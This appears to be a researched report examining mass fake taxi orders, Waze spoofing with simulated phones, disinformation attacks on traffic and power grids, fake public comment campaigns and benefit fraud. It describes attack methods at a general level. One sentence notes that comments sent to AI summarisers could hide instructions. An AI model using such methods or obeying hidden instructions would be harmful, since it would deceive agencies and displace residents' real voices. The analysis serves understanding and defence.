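The smallest figures come from Yandex. Vice's *Hackers Create Traffic Jam in Moscow by Ordering Dozens of Taxis* quotes a spokesperson who said that "several dozen drivers" had received bulk orders to the Fili district and that the company had resolved the problem in less than an hour. Yandex also told Forbes Russia that drivers had spent about 40 minutes in the jam, according to Security Affairs (2022). Both statements can be true, since drivers may have got out of the jam before the company had fully resolved the problem.

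Other reports describe a longer jam. Security Affairs itself wrote that the avenue was completely blocked for more than two hours. *Hacked Russian Taxi App Orders Dozens of Cabs to the Same Address* (Holderith, 2022) cited Russian media for a range of 40 minutes to two hours. The Runway, an Australian air force website, repeated a claim of three hours. The longest estimate, four hours, appears in Bournemouth University CERT's *Anonymous hacks Russian Taxi App to create a huge traffic jam* (2022), which took it from another website and put the number of taxis at 60 to 80.

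The best-supported version is several dozen taxis and a jam of 40 minutes to an hour, because Yandex had the orders and the drivers' locations, although it had a reason to play the incident down. Sixty to 80 taxis would fit "several dozen", but nobody gave evidence that the jam lasted three or four hours. Two hours is more plausible, because a queue on a busy road can last longer than its cause.

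Twitter accounts claiming to speak for Anonymous, a loose hacker collective, took responsibility. According to Engadget's *Anonymous claims responsibility for Moscow traffic jam tied to app exploit* (2022), one said the group had worked with the IT Army of Ukraine, a volunteer organisation formed at the start of Russia's full-scale invasion. Yandex did not confirm who was responsible. Anybody can use the name Anonymous, so the claim is weak evidence, though the group had attacked other Russian targets that year. If it is true, this is one of the few cases here in which a declared enemy disrupted a company's daily work for its own sake, the kind of attack Mazarr and colleagues at RAND expected. The disruption was small, and no one seems to have measured whether Muscovites trusted the service less afterwards.

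It is also unclear whether the attackers broke into Yandex's computers or sent false orders through customer accounts. Newsweek reported that the company had fixed a technical vulnerability, which suggests a break-in of some kind, but Yandex declined to give Vice details. The company said it had improved the algorithm that detects and prevents such attacks. It also promised to resolve the issue of drivers' compensation, and The National Law Review reported that it would pay them.

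### Why a dispatch system believes an order

A taxi company can check that an account has a working phone number and a payment card, but neither proves that anyone is waiting for the car. Suppose one order in 1,000 is false and wastes 15 minutes of a driver's time. A check that delayed every order by 30 seconds would make honest customers wait a total of about 500 minutes for each false order it stopped. The company therefore sends the car without this check, and the driver learns on arrival whether anyone is waiting.

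A false order can also harm a customer whose own order is genuine. In *Adversarial Booking Attack for Autonomous On-demand Mobility Services*, Lei and Ukkusuri studied batch matching, which major services such as Uber and Didi use. The software collects orders for a short time, then pairs them with free cars to get the best overall score.

Suppose the dispatch software minimises total driving time. Car A is 4 minutes from Lena, an honest customer, and car B is 12 minutes from her, so she would normally get car A. Then someone places a false order 1 minute from car A and 15 minutes from car B. Sending A to Lena and B to the false customer would take 4 + 15 = 19 minutes of driving, while sending B to Lena and A to the false customer would take 12 + 1 = 13. The software correctly picks the shorter total, but because it treats the false order as real, Lena waits 12 minutes instead of 4.

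Lei and Ukkusuri simulated such bookings in New York over three working days in April 2023, with a 30-minute attack in the middle of each 90-minute run. As protection, the simulated platform allowed each account only one request at a time and made it wait five minutes after cancelling. A limited number of compromised accounts still reduced the service's performance significantly. But the simulated attacker knew where every vacant car was and could closely approximate the scores the software used for matching. Few real attackers would know so much. The researchers concluded that sharing the live locations of vacant cars is a serious risk.

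A platform can apply stricter checks only when orders look unusual, such as 40 to one address within a few minutes. Yandex probably made this kind of change. The checks don't affect customers placing ordinary orders, but a crowd leaving a theatre produces the same pattern and would trigger them too.

### Fifty driverless cars on a dead-end street

In July 2025, the software engineer Riley Walz organised a prank in which about 50 people gathered at dusk on what he called San Francisco's longest dead-end street and each ordered a Waymo driverless taxi. Hoodline (2025) places them on Telegraph Hill Boulevard, near Coit Tower. When the cars arrived, nobody got in. Waymo charged each person a $5 no-show fee (SFist, 2025), or about $250 in total. The company eventually stopped all rides within two blocks until the morning.

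Walz made the prank public in October and called it the first "WAYMO DDOS", after the distributed denial-of-service attacks that overwhelm websites with traffic. Most of what is known about it comes from him. Waymo did not respond to Hong's request for comment for *A San Francisco 'tech prankster' got 50 Waymos ordered onto the same* (2026). Hong's article leaves out the two-block limit, which makes the shutdown sound much larger than it was.

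The customers used real accounts and gave their true locations, but they did not intend to travel. Walz thought that the situation was probably not much different from the end of a big concert and that Waymo had handled it well. The comparison is fair, and it shows why better identity checks would not have helped. A higher no-show fee might have helped, but it would also punish honest customers who miss a car.

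Robotaxis have also blocked streets without a prank. On one Fourth of July holiday, Waymo cars backed up San Francisco traffic for blocks, and some had to be towed after their batteries ran down, according to Gazetteer SF. One driver spent two hours in the jam, compared with the 40 minutes Yandex gave for its drivers in Moscow. Waymo partly blamed unplanned road closures. In 2022, faulty software stranded several driverless Cruise taxis at a San Francisco intersection for hours. An attacker who wanted to discredit these services would have to cause considerably more disruption than their ordinary failures do for anyone to notice a difference.

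### A handcart of phones and cars that did not exist

Navigation apps infer traffic from their users' phones, so many phones moving slowly along a street look like a jam. In 2020 the German artist Simon Weckert pulled 99 second-hand phones in a handcart along a nearly empty street in Berlin, and Google Maps coloured the street red. Android Authority's *A guy carted 99 phones around to create traffic jams* (2020) reports that each phone had its own SIM card and was running Google Maps navigation.

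9to5Google pointed out that the app would then steer other drivers away from the street. That follows from how the app works, but nobody seems to have counted the drivers who took another route. One man with a cart can affect only the street he is on. Weckert intended the performance as art about how digital maps influence real cities.

Simulating phones in software is much cheaper than using real ones. *Exploiting Social Navigation* (2014) describes the first such test on Waze, an app that relies heavily on its users' reports. Simulated drivers created false jams that changed the routes Waze suggested. *Defending against Sybil Devices in Crowdsourced Mapping Services* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2015) showed that one computer could run thousands of simulated cars. One slow simulated car was enough to make Waze display a jam on an empty road, and Waze rerouted a test user once a detour looked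 faster.

To avoid misleading real drivers, the researchers worked on remote roads in the early hours and stopped if a Waze user came near. Their result for a single car is therefore weak evidence of what would happen on a busy street, where real drivers' phones would report normal speeds. They tested that situation only with more simulated cars. Three slow ones kept a false jam on the map for 50 minutes while two others imitated honest drivers. An attacker would need far more simulated cars on a road with hundreds of real users.

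The false jams also did not appear on Google Maps, although false reports of accidents and roadworks did. *Characterizing Improper Input Validation Vulnerabilities of Mobile Crowdsourcing Services* (2021) reports a similar result for Transit, a public transport app that accepted 97 of 100 fake bus journeys but did not always show the fake bus to other users.

Wang and colleagues told Google about their findings before publishing them. In April 2016 Waze began collecting locations only while a user was driving, and hiding where trips started and ended. These changes mainly protected users from being followed, which the researchers had also shown was possible. The researchers warned that simulated cars remained a problem.

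They proposed that phones passing near each other record the meeting. A simulated car cannot physically pass a real phone, so an attacker can link it to real users only through real phones that the attacker owns. In a computer model of this defence, an attacker who wanted to keep 3,000 simulated cars partly hidden needed 500 physical phones and 60,000 recorded meetings. Weckert's phones would probably have passed the test, since they were real and people walked past them, but he could not have used the same method with 3,000 phones.

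### A simulated day of false alerts in Chicago

Larger attacks have only been simulated, and in the best-known simulations the attacker misleads people directly rather than through an app. *Traffic networks are vulnerable to disinformation attacks* (Waniek, Raman and colleagues, 2021) modelled a day of traffic in Chicago with more than five million trips. In one version, false accident warnings made drivers avoid ten stretches of road. In the other, a false advertisement for a sale drew them to one shop in the city centre.

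The researchers first asked people online how they would react. Of 3,301 people who saw a text message about an accident, 89 per cent rated their likelihood of changing route at 6 or more out of 10. For the sale, the figure was 50 per cent of 1,000 people. Because people may overstate what they would do, the researchers then ran the model with a range of compliance rates.

About 1,100 trips took at least an hour longer if a quarter of drivers obeyed the accident warnings, and about 29,300 did if three-quarters obeyed. The larger figure is less than 0.6 per cent of the day's trips. When half of drivers obeyed, 9.28 per cent of drivers had a slower journey and 7.33 per cent had a faster one, partly because other cars had left their route. When the false sale drew a tenth of the drivers who would have passed within a kilometre of the shop, about 20,000 vehicles converged on it. Traffic nearby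 became much heavier, but the vast majority of trips that stayed more than a kilometre away had almost no delay.

The compliance rates are the weakest part of the model because they are shares of all the drivers concerned, not just of those who see the message. If a false accident warning reached one driver in ten and 89 per cent of them obeyed it, only about 9 per cent of drivers would change route, far below the quarter that produced 1,100 long delays. In the model, the false warnings also stayed up for 24 hours and drivers took the shortest route even when it was jammed, whereas real navigation apps would send many of them another way.

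Waniek and colleagues recommended that navigation apps ask people near a reported accident to confirm it, as Waze already did. This should help against a false text message. It is less reliable against simulated cars, which Wang and colleagues found could be used to confirm each other's false reports.

### False discounts and London's electricity

An earlier study by several of the same researchers, *How weaponizing disinformation can bring down a city's power grid* (Raman, AlShebli and colleagues, 2020), considered a hypothetical attack on the power supply. Households in Greater London would receive a message offering half-price electricity from 8 to 10 p.m. Those who believed it would shift their electricity use, especially electric car charging, into the hours when demand was already highest.

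The model cut off a power line when

(P_attack − P_normal) ÷ P_normal > 0.10,

where P_normal is the line's usual peak load and P_attack is its peak during the attack. A line that normally peaks at 500 kilowatts would therefore fail above 550, along with every line it feeds. With electric cars in 20 per cent of homes and 17 per cent of people following the message, 35.4 per cent of consumers lost power. If lines could bear 15 per cent above their usual peak, the figure fell to 5.9 per cent, and at 20 per cent it was 1.4 per cent. A modest change in one assumption thus removed nearly all of the blackout.

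To estimate how many people would follow the message, Raman and colleagues surveyed 5,124 people and converted their answers into probabilities in three ways. A self-rated likelihood of 5 out of 10 became a 50, 25 or 12.5 per cent chance of following the message. The researchers then modelled recipients forwarding the message to friends. If the attacker first reached 30 per cent of the population, between 9.4 and 26.8 per cent of people in the model followed it. With electric cars in 15 per cent of homes, this caused a blackout for between 5.6 and 100 per cent of residents.

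The researchers concluded from a simulation that false messages can black out a heavily loaded grid completely, but their model of the grid is partly guesswork. London's real network data are secret, so they assumed that power lines follow the streets and treated every building as a home. They also left out any response by the power company, arguing that extra generation would not help an overloaded line, and did not let people who recognized the message as false warn their friends. *Social Collective Attack Model and Procedures for Large-Scale Cyber-Physical Systems* describes a similar simulation, with 10,000 users, that did let people check a false message or forget it.

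Drivers and households can also learn from a bad experience. *Day-to-Day Traffic Network Modeling under Route-Guidance Misinformation* (2026) models this by letting drivers' trust in their navigation app change over time. In the model, an attacker makes chosen routes look faster than they are. At an attack strength of 0.4, for example, a 30-minute route appears to take 18 minutes, and a driver who takes it finds out the same day that the estimate was wrong. The paper calls its attack a "stylized upper-bound stressor" and leaves out the platform's defences, so it tests how a road network might cope and is not a forecast.

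A simulation can show that a jam or blackout would follow if enough people acted on a false message, but not whether they would act on it, and a survey of intentions is a poor way to find out. Waniek and colleagues considered sending false alerts to real drivers and saw serious ethical and safety problems. A safer test is possible for electricity because power companies already send customers genuine discount offers. The companies' meter readings could show how many households move their consumption within a few hours of receiving an offer.

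## Mass-produced comments and complaints sent to public agencies

Public agencies often invite comments before they adopt a rule. People make the final decision, but campaign firms use software to write and send comments, and agencies use it to receive, count and sort them. An official who has no time to read 20,000 emails may see only a summary and a total. US federal agencies are supposed to weigh the arguments in comments rather than count them, but a large total can still give officials a reason, or an excuse, to decide one way.

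### Fake comments on net neutrality

In 2017 the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), the US communications regulator, proposed to repeal its net neutrality rules, which stopped internet providers from blocking or slowing websites, or charging companies for faster delivery. The FCC received a record number of comments, more than 22 million. New York's attorney general, Letitia James, investigated and concluded that nearly 18 million were fake, as Arbel (2021) reported in *New York Attorney General*.

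| Source of the fake comments | Number | Position |
|---|---|---|
| Campaign paid for by Broadband for America, an industry group | More than 8.5 million | For repeal |
| A 19-year-old in California | More than 7.7 million | Against repeal |
| Unidentified | More than 1.6 million | Against repeal |

The fake comments against repeal therefore slightly outnumbered those in favour, but the FCC repealed the rules. Many of the unidentified comments gave addresses outside the United States. A foreign government could have sent them, but anyone can enter a foreign address in a web form.

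Broadband for America, whose members include AT&T and Comcast, spent $4.2 million on its campaign, or about 50 cents per fake comment. The organisers hired lead generators, firms that collect and sell people's contact details. These firms were supposed to use advertisements and prizes to persuade people to sign comments, but nearly all of them invented people's consent. BuzzFeed News' *A New Report Details A “Secret Campaign”* describes how one firm, LCX, claimed to have recruited 1.5 million people but had copied about 1.4 million names from stolen records posted online, and most of the rest from its own work on an earlier FCC proceeding. The names and contact details belonged to real people, so checking that each person existed would not have exposed the fraud.

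Internal documents show that the campaign's organisers wanted to give FCC chairman Ajit Pai "volume and intellectual cover" for the repeal. Pai had voted against the rules in 2015 and needed little persuading, so the comments may have made the repeal look more popular without making it more likely.

James's office criticised the organisers for ignoring warning signs and hiding the industry's role, but found no evidence that the broadband companies knew of the fraud and concluded that they had not broken New York law. Instead, the lead generators Fluent, Opt-Intelligence and React2Media agreed in 2021 to pay more than $4.4 million, and LCX, Lead ID and Ifficient agreed in 2023 to pay $615,000, according to Insurance Journal (2023). LCX and its owners paid $500,000 of the 2023 total. Counting some 900,000 comments to two other federal bodies that also used responses LCX had fabricated, the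 penalty came to about 21 cents per fake comment. A penalty of that size would deter a firm only if it earned less than that per comment or expected to lose future clients.

All this happened five years before ChatGPT. The lead generators needed lists of names more than they needed original prose.

### CiviClick and the Southern California heating rules

The South Coast Air Quality Management District regulates air pollution for more than 17 million people in and around Los Angeles. In June 2025 its board considered rules to shift sales from gas heaters to electric heat pumps. Manufacturers would have paid a fee for each gas appliance they sold, but customers could still have bought one. The district received more than 20,000 emails opposing the rules, while most items on the board's agenda attract fewer than ten comments. The board rejected the rules 7 to 5.

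The Los Angeles Times later revealed that the emails had come through CiviClick, a Washington, D.C. company that advertises an "AI-powered grassroots advocacy platform". Government Technology's *AI-Generated Comments Swayed California Air Decision* reprints the investigation. CiviClick had been hired by Matt Klink, a public affairs consultant and partner at a lobbying firm whose clients include Sempra. Sempra is the parent of the Southern California Gas Company (SoCalGas), which opposed the rules. Klink did not answer the newspaper's questions about who had paid for the campaign, and his link to Sempra does not prove that SoCalGas did.

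The district's staff contacted 172 people whose names were on the emails. Only five replied, according to Takemura, in *Did fake comments sink SoCal clean heat rules?* Two confirmed that they had sent a letter, and three said they knew nothing about one. These replies are good evidence that some of the emails were unauthorised, but they are almost useless for estimating how many. The number of fakes among the 172 could be anywhere from 3, if everyone who didn't reply had sent an email, to 170, if none of them had. The lower figure would mean about 350 fakes in the whole batch. Even if the five who replied were typical, a sample that small is consistent with any share from about 15 to 95 per cent. They may well not have been typical, because people whose names have been misused have more reason to reply. Someone who clicked a button months earlier might also have forgotten doing so.

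A Sierra Club campaigner reached four more people on the list, who also said they had not sent emails. The Sierra Club, an environmental group, supported the rules, so it had a reason to look for forgeries. Staff also noticed that one email thanked the agency's executive officer, Wayne Nastri, for opposing a rule that his agency had written. They noticed, too, that several messages came from a single CiviClick address under different people's names, which looks suspicious but might also happen when a platform forwards letters for its users.

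CiviClick's chief executive, Chazz Clevinger, said the company had contacted more than half a million people in the region. About one in 25 of them would have had to agree to send a message. CiviClick denies sending emails without consent. Clevinger denied using AI to write the emails, although he confirmed that the company sells AI tools for personalising messages. Many accounts describe the emails as AI-generated, but the Los Angeles Times reported that it was unclear how the campaign had used AI.

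Associations of California cities and counties also overstated the evidence, telling legislators that "many" people had disowned their emails when the district asked, when only three had. Whether the named person agreed to a letter matters more than who wrote it, since a resident can approve an AI-written letter that expresses their real opinion, and someone can forge a letter by hand. The best evidence of consent would be CiviClick's records of when and how each person agreed, which an investigator could subpoena.

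#### Did the emails change the vote?

People inside the agency told the Los Angeles Times that the emails had almost certainly influenced the board. Klink first said, in a sponsored article aimed at other campaign professionals, that the platform had "made the ultimate difference". When the newspaper began asking questions, he described the emails as one part of a larger effort that had brought in almost 40 local governments and almost 100 business and community groups. Like Alp Services reporting to its client, Klink had an incentive to exaggerate the emails' effect when he was advertising, but also to play down their role once they were under suspicion.

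The board faced plenty of other pressure. The US attorney in Los Angeles, Bill Essayli, had threatened to challenge any penalty on gas appliances in court. SoCalGas and its allies had wrongly described the rules as a ban, according to Legal Planet's *A.I. Pollution in the Air — and the Public Comments* (2026). About 250 people joined the meeting in person or online, and many objected to the cost of new wiring and appliances. One changed vote would have produced a 6–6 tie, which normally isn't enough to pass a rule. The emails therefore probably decided the result only if they swayed at least two members, which is possible but unproven.

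Even if every email was genuine, the 20,000 senders made up about 0.1 per cent of the district's population, and a campaign had sought them out because they were likely to object. A properly drawn survey of 1,000 residents would have given the board a much better idea of public opinion.

#### Calls for an investigation

In March 2026, 22 state and local officials asked California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, and four district attorneys to investigate, according to Sierra Club's *California lawmakers urge Attorney General to investigate AI astroturf campaign* (2026). Astroturfing means faking grassroots support. Takemura reported that no formal investigation had begun by mid-March, and none seems to have become public since. The district's own inquiry was inconclusive. The district considered checking comments more aggressively and creating a secure portal for submitting them. The board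 had sent the heating rules back to a committee without a timetable.

The officials' letter also covered a campaign around San Francisco, where the Bay Area Council, a business group, had used a platform called Speak4 to send emails about the local air district's rules on gas appliances. At least ten people, including Anthony Clewis, told the San Francisco Chronicle that they had never written the emails sent in their names.

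Green (2026), in *Chevron Gave $150K to Bay Area Group Accused of Using AI*, reported that the software company sent at least 85 emails. Green also found that the oil company Chevron gave the council about $150,000 in the second quarter of 2026. The council would not say what the money was for, and the Chronicle had already exposed some of the emails by then, so the payment is weak evidence that Chevron funded them. The Bay Area Air District announced that on 4 November 2026 the board delayed its water-heater rule by a year and exempted low-income owners. The exemption suggests that the board took seriously the cost to poorer households, which also concerned real residents.

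### Surges without an organiser

Many recent surges have no campaign behind them. In *Characterizing Agentic Flooding of Government Services*, Schmitz, Hammond and Chan (2026) collected 84 possible cases in 11 countries. They define agentic flooding as a surge in the volume or complexity of requests, caused by AI agents, that puts a service under substantial strain. They count ordinary chatbots that can search the web as agents.

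The researchers used an LLM to search for cases in 12 countries and 13 areas of government, such as benefits, courts and public consultations. It proposed 2,288 services. The researchers kept a case only if AI could plausibly have made requests easier to submit, there was evidence that demand had changed, and an official or a reputable outside source attributed the change to AI. Fewer than one candidate in 25 met all three conditions, and a human reviewer checked every case in the final collection.

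In 87 per cent of the cases, people used LLMs to produce text with little effort and handled the rest of the process themselves. Schmitz and colleagues found no clear sign of AI agents navigating government websites on their own. Most users seemed to be acting in good faith. In Germany, some social courts, which hear disputes over benefits, blamed AI for most of a 55 per cent rise in cases in 2025. Claimants there now contest refusals more often because doing so has become easy, but there is no evidence that they win more often. A few users were dishonest, such as people in Brazil who supported disability claims with AI-generated medical certificates. Organised campaigns accounted for only a handful of cases.

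Including only cases that somebody blamed on AI makes each case more credible but biases the collection. Officials can often recognise a chatbot's prose in a long letter, but they are less likely to notice when an agent fills in a short form, because the result looks the same as one filled in by hand. Officials with a backlog may also find it convenient to blame AI for a rise in submissions caused by cuts or a change in the law. Only 25 of the cases had figures for volume over time, and some of the surges began before ChatGPT was released in November 2022. Schmitz and colleagues accept that their data cannot show how common flooding is or how much of it AI causes.

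Requests became longer or more complex in 90 per cent of the cases, and their number rose in 60 per cent. Longer requests can overwhelm an office even if their number stays the same. Suppose an office receives 1,000 complaints a month and each takes 20 minutes to read, or about 333 hours in total. If complaints written with chatbots take three times as long to read, the total rises to 1,000 hours. Some submissions to the German courts ran to more than 4,000 pages.

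The damage so far has been moderate, and some of it comes from a welcome change. More people are claiming what the law entitles them to, after complicated forms had discouraged them, and agencies had set their budgets on the assumption that these people would not file.

### Honest and hostile floods look alike

Suppose an agency receives two batches of 5,000 emails about a new road. A residents' association wrote one, and each of its members clicked a button to add their name. A contractor sent the other using names from a stolen customer list. Both batches use the same few paragraphs, come from one computer and arrive within an hour. If an LLM has reworded every email, both look more spontaneous than they are. The batches differ in whether the 5,000 people agreed, and the agency can learn that only by asking them. At the response rate in Southern California, it would have to contact about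 3,400 of them to get 100 replies.

Motive is even harder to determine. A resident who sends 300 requests for documents may be investigating corruption or trying to punish the office, and the staff must process them all either way.

Many US states let one voter challenge another's registration, for example because the other person seems to have moved. Activists file these challenges in bulk by comparing the voter roll with other lists, such as records of address changes, and submitting every apparent match. Before Georgia's Senate run-offs in January 2021, the Texas group True the Vote announced challenges to more than 360,000 voters.

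Challengers say that officials leave outdated names on the rolls, that someone could vote under those names, and that citizens have a right to check. Election officials reply that they already update the rolls under federal law. That law generally requires them to send a notice and wait for two federal general elections before removing someone who seems to have moved but hasn't confirmed it. They also point out that a match is weak evidence of a move, because a student or soldier can receive mail elsewhere without giving up their home, and that mass challenges take staff away from preparing for an election. In 2024 a federal judge found True the Vote's list unreliable but ruled that the group had not intimidated voters.

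Mass challenges to voter registrations can identify outdated entries, but they can also cause eligible voters to lose their registration. Suppose a county receives 5,000 challenges, and 4,000 concern people who really have moved. Reviewing them at 15 minutes each takes 1,250 hours. If staff accept them all to save time, 1,000 eligible voters lose their registration, while rejecting them all leaves 4,000 outdated entries on the roll. Schmitz and colleagues count voter-roll challenges among the organised hostile campaigns in their collection, a classification many challengers would dispute. Challengers don't need LLMs to use this technique, since a spreadsheet can match two lists.

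### Responses and the people they shut out

Governments had responded in 56 per cent of the cases that Schmitz and colleagues collected, usually with small measures. They introduced AI tools in 25 per cent of the cases, made submitting harder in 17 per cent and made minor changes to the service in 15 per cent. Based on earlier surges, the researchers expect such responses to stop most floods, but they did not measure how well the responses worked. The table compares the main options.

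| Response | What it does well | Who pays for it |
|---|---|---|
| Fees | Discourage casual bulk submissions quickly | People with little money |
| Identity checks | Expose invented people and repeat senders | People without documents, or with a reason to stay anonymous |
| Rate limits | Cap how much one sender can submit | Reporters, charities and lawyers who file many requests |
| More staff | Shuts nobody out | Taxpayers, and applicants who wait while the agency hires |
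| AI sorting | Copes with large volumes | People whose submissions the software misreads or rejects |

Fees are a poor defence against wealthy campaigns. A $5 charge per email would have added about $100,000 to the cost of the 20,000 emails in Southern California. The rules would have affected an estimated 10 million appliances, and if a tenth had incurred the rules' lowest fee, $50, the industry would have paid $50 million. It could easily have afforded to send the emails, while some residents would have kept quiet to save $5. Australia considered bringing back fees for freedom of information requests after a wave of AI-written requests. In many countries the law forbids charging people to apply for welfare.

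An identity check must confirm that the named person agreed to the comment as well as that the person exists, because the names in the FCC's files were real. An agency could email each named person a link and count a comment only after they click it. This would have stopped much of the lead generators' work if they had used people's real email addresses, but it would also discard honest comments from anyone who missed the email. A national digital identity is a stronger check and lets an agency limit how many comments each person submits. However, it would expose people who have good reason to comment anonymously, such as an employee who criticises a local factory. Criminals who claim benefits in other people's names have also learned to pass identity checks.

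Limits on the number of submissions do not prevent a single appeal of 4,000 pages. A page limit would help, but it could hurt someone with an unusually complicated case. Japan's authorities blocked certain IP addresses during a consultation on energy policy, which can also silence other people in the same household or office. The Netherlands responded more precisely to a surge of objections to property valuations by stopping intermediaries from collecting fees on certain types of objection. This removed the intermediaries' incentive to file in bulk, while owners could still object themselves.

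Hiring more staff is the fairest response, but a sender can produce text faster than an agency can recruit people to read it. Redesigning a service can also increase capacity, since a form with set fields takes less time to process than a long letter. But a large redesign may take years, and a form may leave no room for an unexpected fact that should change the decision. Schmitz and colleagues recommend that governments prepare before a surge by checking which services are most exposed, building digital identity into them and clarifying which responses the law allows.

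AI can group similar comments and summarise their arguments, which would make the number of comments less important. Some British councils already use it to analyse responses to planning consultations. But a submission could contain hidden instructions like those in the research papers, so staff would need to read a sample themselves. Using AI to reject comments is riskier. In June 2026, some US agencies were considering systems to screen out AI-generated comments, according to Political Wire's *AI-Powered Emails Invade Public Comments Process* (2026). If residents sent 10,000 honest comments and wrote 3,000 of them with a chatbot's help, a perfect detector of AI text would reject all 3,000. Many of those would come from people who find formal English hard. The detector would also accept forged comments copied from a human's letter.

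California tried to draw this distinction in SB 1159, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed on 30 September 2026. LegiScan's *CA SB1159* (2026) records no votes against it. The law forbids knowingly using AI to pretend that a real person has contacted a government agency (GovBuddy, *SB 1159*, 2026). People may still use AI for their own comments and requests if the volume is roughly what one person might ordinarily send.

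Two civil liberties groups opposed the bill. According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1159* (2026), the First Amendment Coalition feared that an agency could declare somebody an AI and ignore their request for records. Oakland Privacy argued that officials could tell real comments from fake ones only by investigating people's identities, although California lets people comment at local meetings under an alias. The committee's amendments protected people who use AI for help, but did not settle how an agency should check. The law lets agencies use detection tools that AI companies must provide, but the committee describes these as tools for images, audio and video, so they may not help with an email.

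The ban on impersonation also applies only when the impersonator uses AI, so it might not have covered LCX, which copied its names from stolen records. If Clevinger's denial is true, it would not have covered CiviClick's emails either, even though Senator Christopher Cabaldon cited them as a reason for the bill. Other laws against fraud or identity theft might still apply, but a ban on submitting comments in another person's name without consent, with or without AI, would have covered both cases.

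## Identity fraud against US jobless benefits and college aid

The marketing firm LCX copied names from stolen records to make a lobbying campaign look popular. In 2020 and 2021, fraud rings used similar records to claim unemployment benefits from American states, and other thieves have used such records to enrol at community colleges and collect student aid. States and colleges responded with software that flags suspicious applications. In California, this software stopped payments on at least 600,000 legitimate claims.

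### Paying people on their own word

Each US state runs its own unemployment insurance. *The 2022-23 Budget*, a report by the California legislature's nonpartisan advisers, the Legislative Analyst's Office, describes that state's normal checks. The Employment Development Department (EDD) compares a claimant's details with Social Security and driving-licence records, and the wages claimed with those that employers have reported. The former employer can also object. The first comparison shows only that the details belong together, so a thief who has a nurse's real name, date of birth and Social Security number will pass it. The employer's chance to object is a better safeguard, since the nurse's hospital knows that she still works there.

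In March 2020 Congress created Pandemic Unemployment Assistance (PUA) for self-employed people and others excluded from ordinary unemployment benefits. Self-employed people had no employer to confirm their claims, and for the first nine months states accepted PUA claimants' own statements that they qualified. The federal government also added $600 a week to every unemployment payment. Claimants could backdate a claim to when they lost their work, and 12 backdated weeks would have brought $7,200 from the supplement alone.

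Claims came in far faster than states could examine them. Turner (2023), the Labor Department's inspector general, testified in *The Greatest Theft of American Tax Dollars* that weekly new claims rose tenfold within three weeks. Many states did not at first apply their usual controls. Turner's auditors found one claim that listed the same three-bedroom house as 90 others and the same email address as 145 others. The likely fraudsters received about $1.57 million. A program that counted claims per address would have caught these claims immediately. In four states, 60.5 per cent of potentially fraudulent claims succeeded between late March and September 2020. Nationwide, more than six million claimants, honest and dishonest, waited a month or more for their money.

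In *Federal Pandemic Spending*, Smith (2023) gave Congress examples from the Secret Service, which investigates financial crime. One ring filed thousands of claims in the names of farm, education and medical workers, and got at least 1,600 of the identities from an insider with access to hospital databases. Losses exceeded $80 million. A ring in South Florida attached invented names to real Social Security numbers and obtained $24 million in pandemic relief. In Pennsylvania, prison inmates filed claims under their own names but lied about their circumstances.

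No single check would have stopped all three groups. Comparing names with Social Security numbers would have exposed the Florida identities but not the stolen ones, whose names and numbers matched. Requiring a photograph of the claimant would have made the stolen identities harder to use, but the inmates could have passed both checks because they used their own identities.

All these false claims were integrity attacks, and most needed no access to a state's computers.

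### Estimates of the loss

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal spending for Congress, estimates in *Unemployment Insurance* (2023) that fraud cost $100 billion to $135 billion from April 2020 to May 2023, or 11 to 15 per cent of all unemployment benefits paid. GAO examined a sample of payments, compared them with other federal records and projected the result to the whole country. The Labor Department thought the estimate was too high. GAO kept its estimate but accepted that nobody would ever know the full amount.

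Turner gave a larger figure of $191 billion or more for improper payments, but that category includes honest mistakes, such as failing to prove a search for work. He also had to apply an error rate from other programmes to PUA, which had none of its own. At a U.S. House of Representatives hearing, a speaker cited an estimate of $400 billion from ID.me, a company that sells identity checks to states and so had an obvious interest in a high number. That would be almost half of everything the programmes paid.

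By May 2023, states had identified only $5.3 billion in fraudulent payments and recovered $1.2 billion. The recovered money was 23 per cent of the fraud they had found, but about 1 per cent of the fraud GAO estimates took place. In March 2026, a congressman citing Labor Department data put the recovered share at 5 per cent (The Washington Times, 2026). According to the same article, some banks wanted to return suspicious money but couldn't find out whom to ask, and feared liability if they froze an account.

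### APT41's share and its motive

In December 2022, a Secret Service spokesperson said hackers linked to the Chinese government had stolen at least $20 million in Covid relief. It was the first time the agency had connected such fraud to a foreign state's hackers. CNN's *US Secret Service accuses Chinese government-linked hackers of stealing $20 million* (2022) reports that the money came from unemployment funds and small-business loans in more than a dozen states. The Secret Service blamed APT41, a group that has allegedly spied for China's Ministry of State Security for years while also stealing for itself.

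It is not known whether anyone in Beijing ordered the theft. When a congressman asked Smith in February 2023, he said he had "no evidence as to what the Chinese Government ordered", according to the transcript published by the U.S. House of Representatives. The congressman also pressed him to agree that state-sponsored Chinese and Russian gangs had committed pandemic fraud, but Smith said only that such groups had also used some of the bank accounts through which the stolen money moved. The Washington Times (2023) nevertheless reported that the Secret Service had confirmed links to criminal organisations backed by both governments. Shared accounts are weaker evidence of a link than that report suggests, because different criminals hire the same "money mules", people in the United States who pass stolen money on for a fee. Smith mentioned one who had sent $12 million abroad.

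In May 2021, the security firm Mandiant began investigating APT41's break-in at one state government's network, and it eventually found at least six such intrusions. The hackers copied personal information, which is useful for both espionage and benefit fraud. In ITPro's *China-backed hackers compromised six US government networks*, Mandiant said it could not determine the purpose, given the group's "history of moonlighting for personal financial gain".

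Greed seems the most likely motive for the Covid thefts. A government that wanted to disrupt American welfare would gain little by stealing $20 million, which is 0.02 per cent of GAO's lower estimate of the total stolen. The Washington Times also mentions one expert's projection that state-backed syndicates stole $140 billion in unemployment money, but that exceeds GAO's upper estimate for all thieves. States may hide behind criminals, as Mazarr and colleagues warned, but there is no public evidence that a state ordered these thefts.

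### California's queue

California had a backlog of unemployment claims before most of the fraud arrived. About 40,000 workers normally filed each week, but an average of 500,000 did in the first two months of the pandemic. Software at the state's Employment Development Department (EDD) approved many claims automatically but sent about 40 per cent to staff, often because of a missing detail or a small discrepancy. Staff could process about 2,000 of these a day. From May to July 2020 they received 24,000 a day, so the backlog could grow by 22,000 a day. It reached 1.7 million in September, which would have taken staff 850 days to clear at that rate of processing.

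A team appointed by the governor found that this work uncovered only one fraudulent claim for every 500 that staff examined more closely, or about four a day at the original pace. The team blamed "a culture of allowing fear of fraud to trump all other considerations". The fear had some basis by then, because false PUA claims rose sharply that summer. But staff spent their time on discrepancies in the paperwork, which careful identity thieves avoid.

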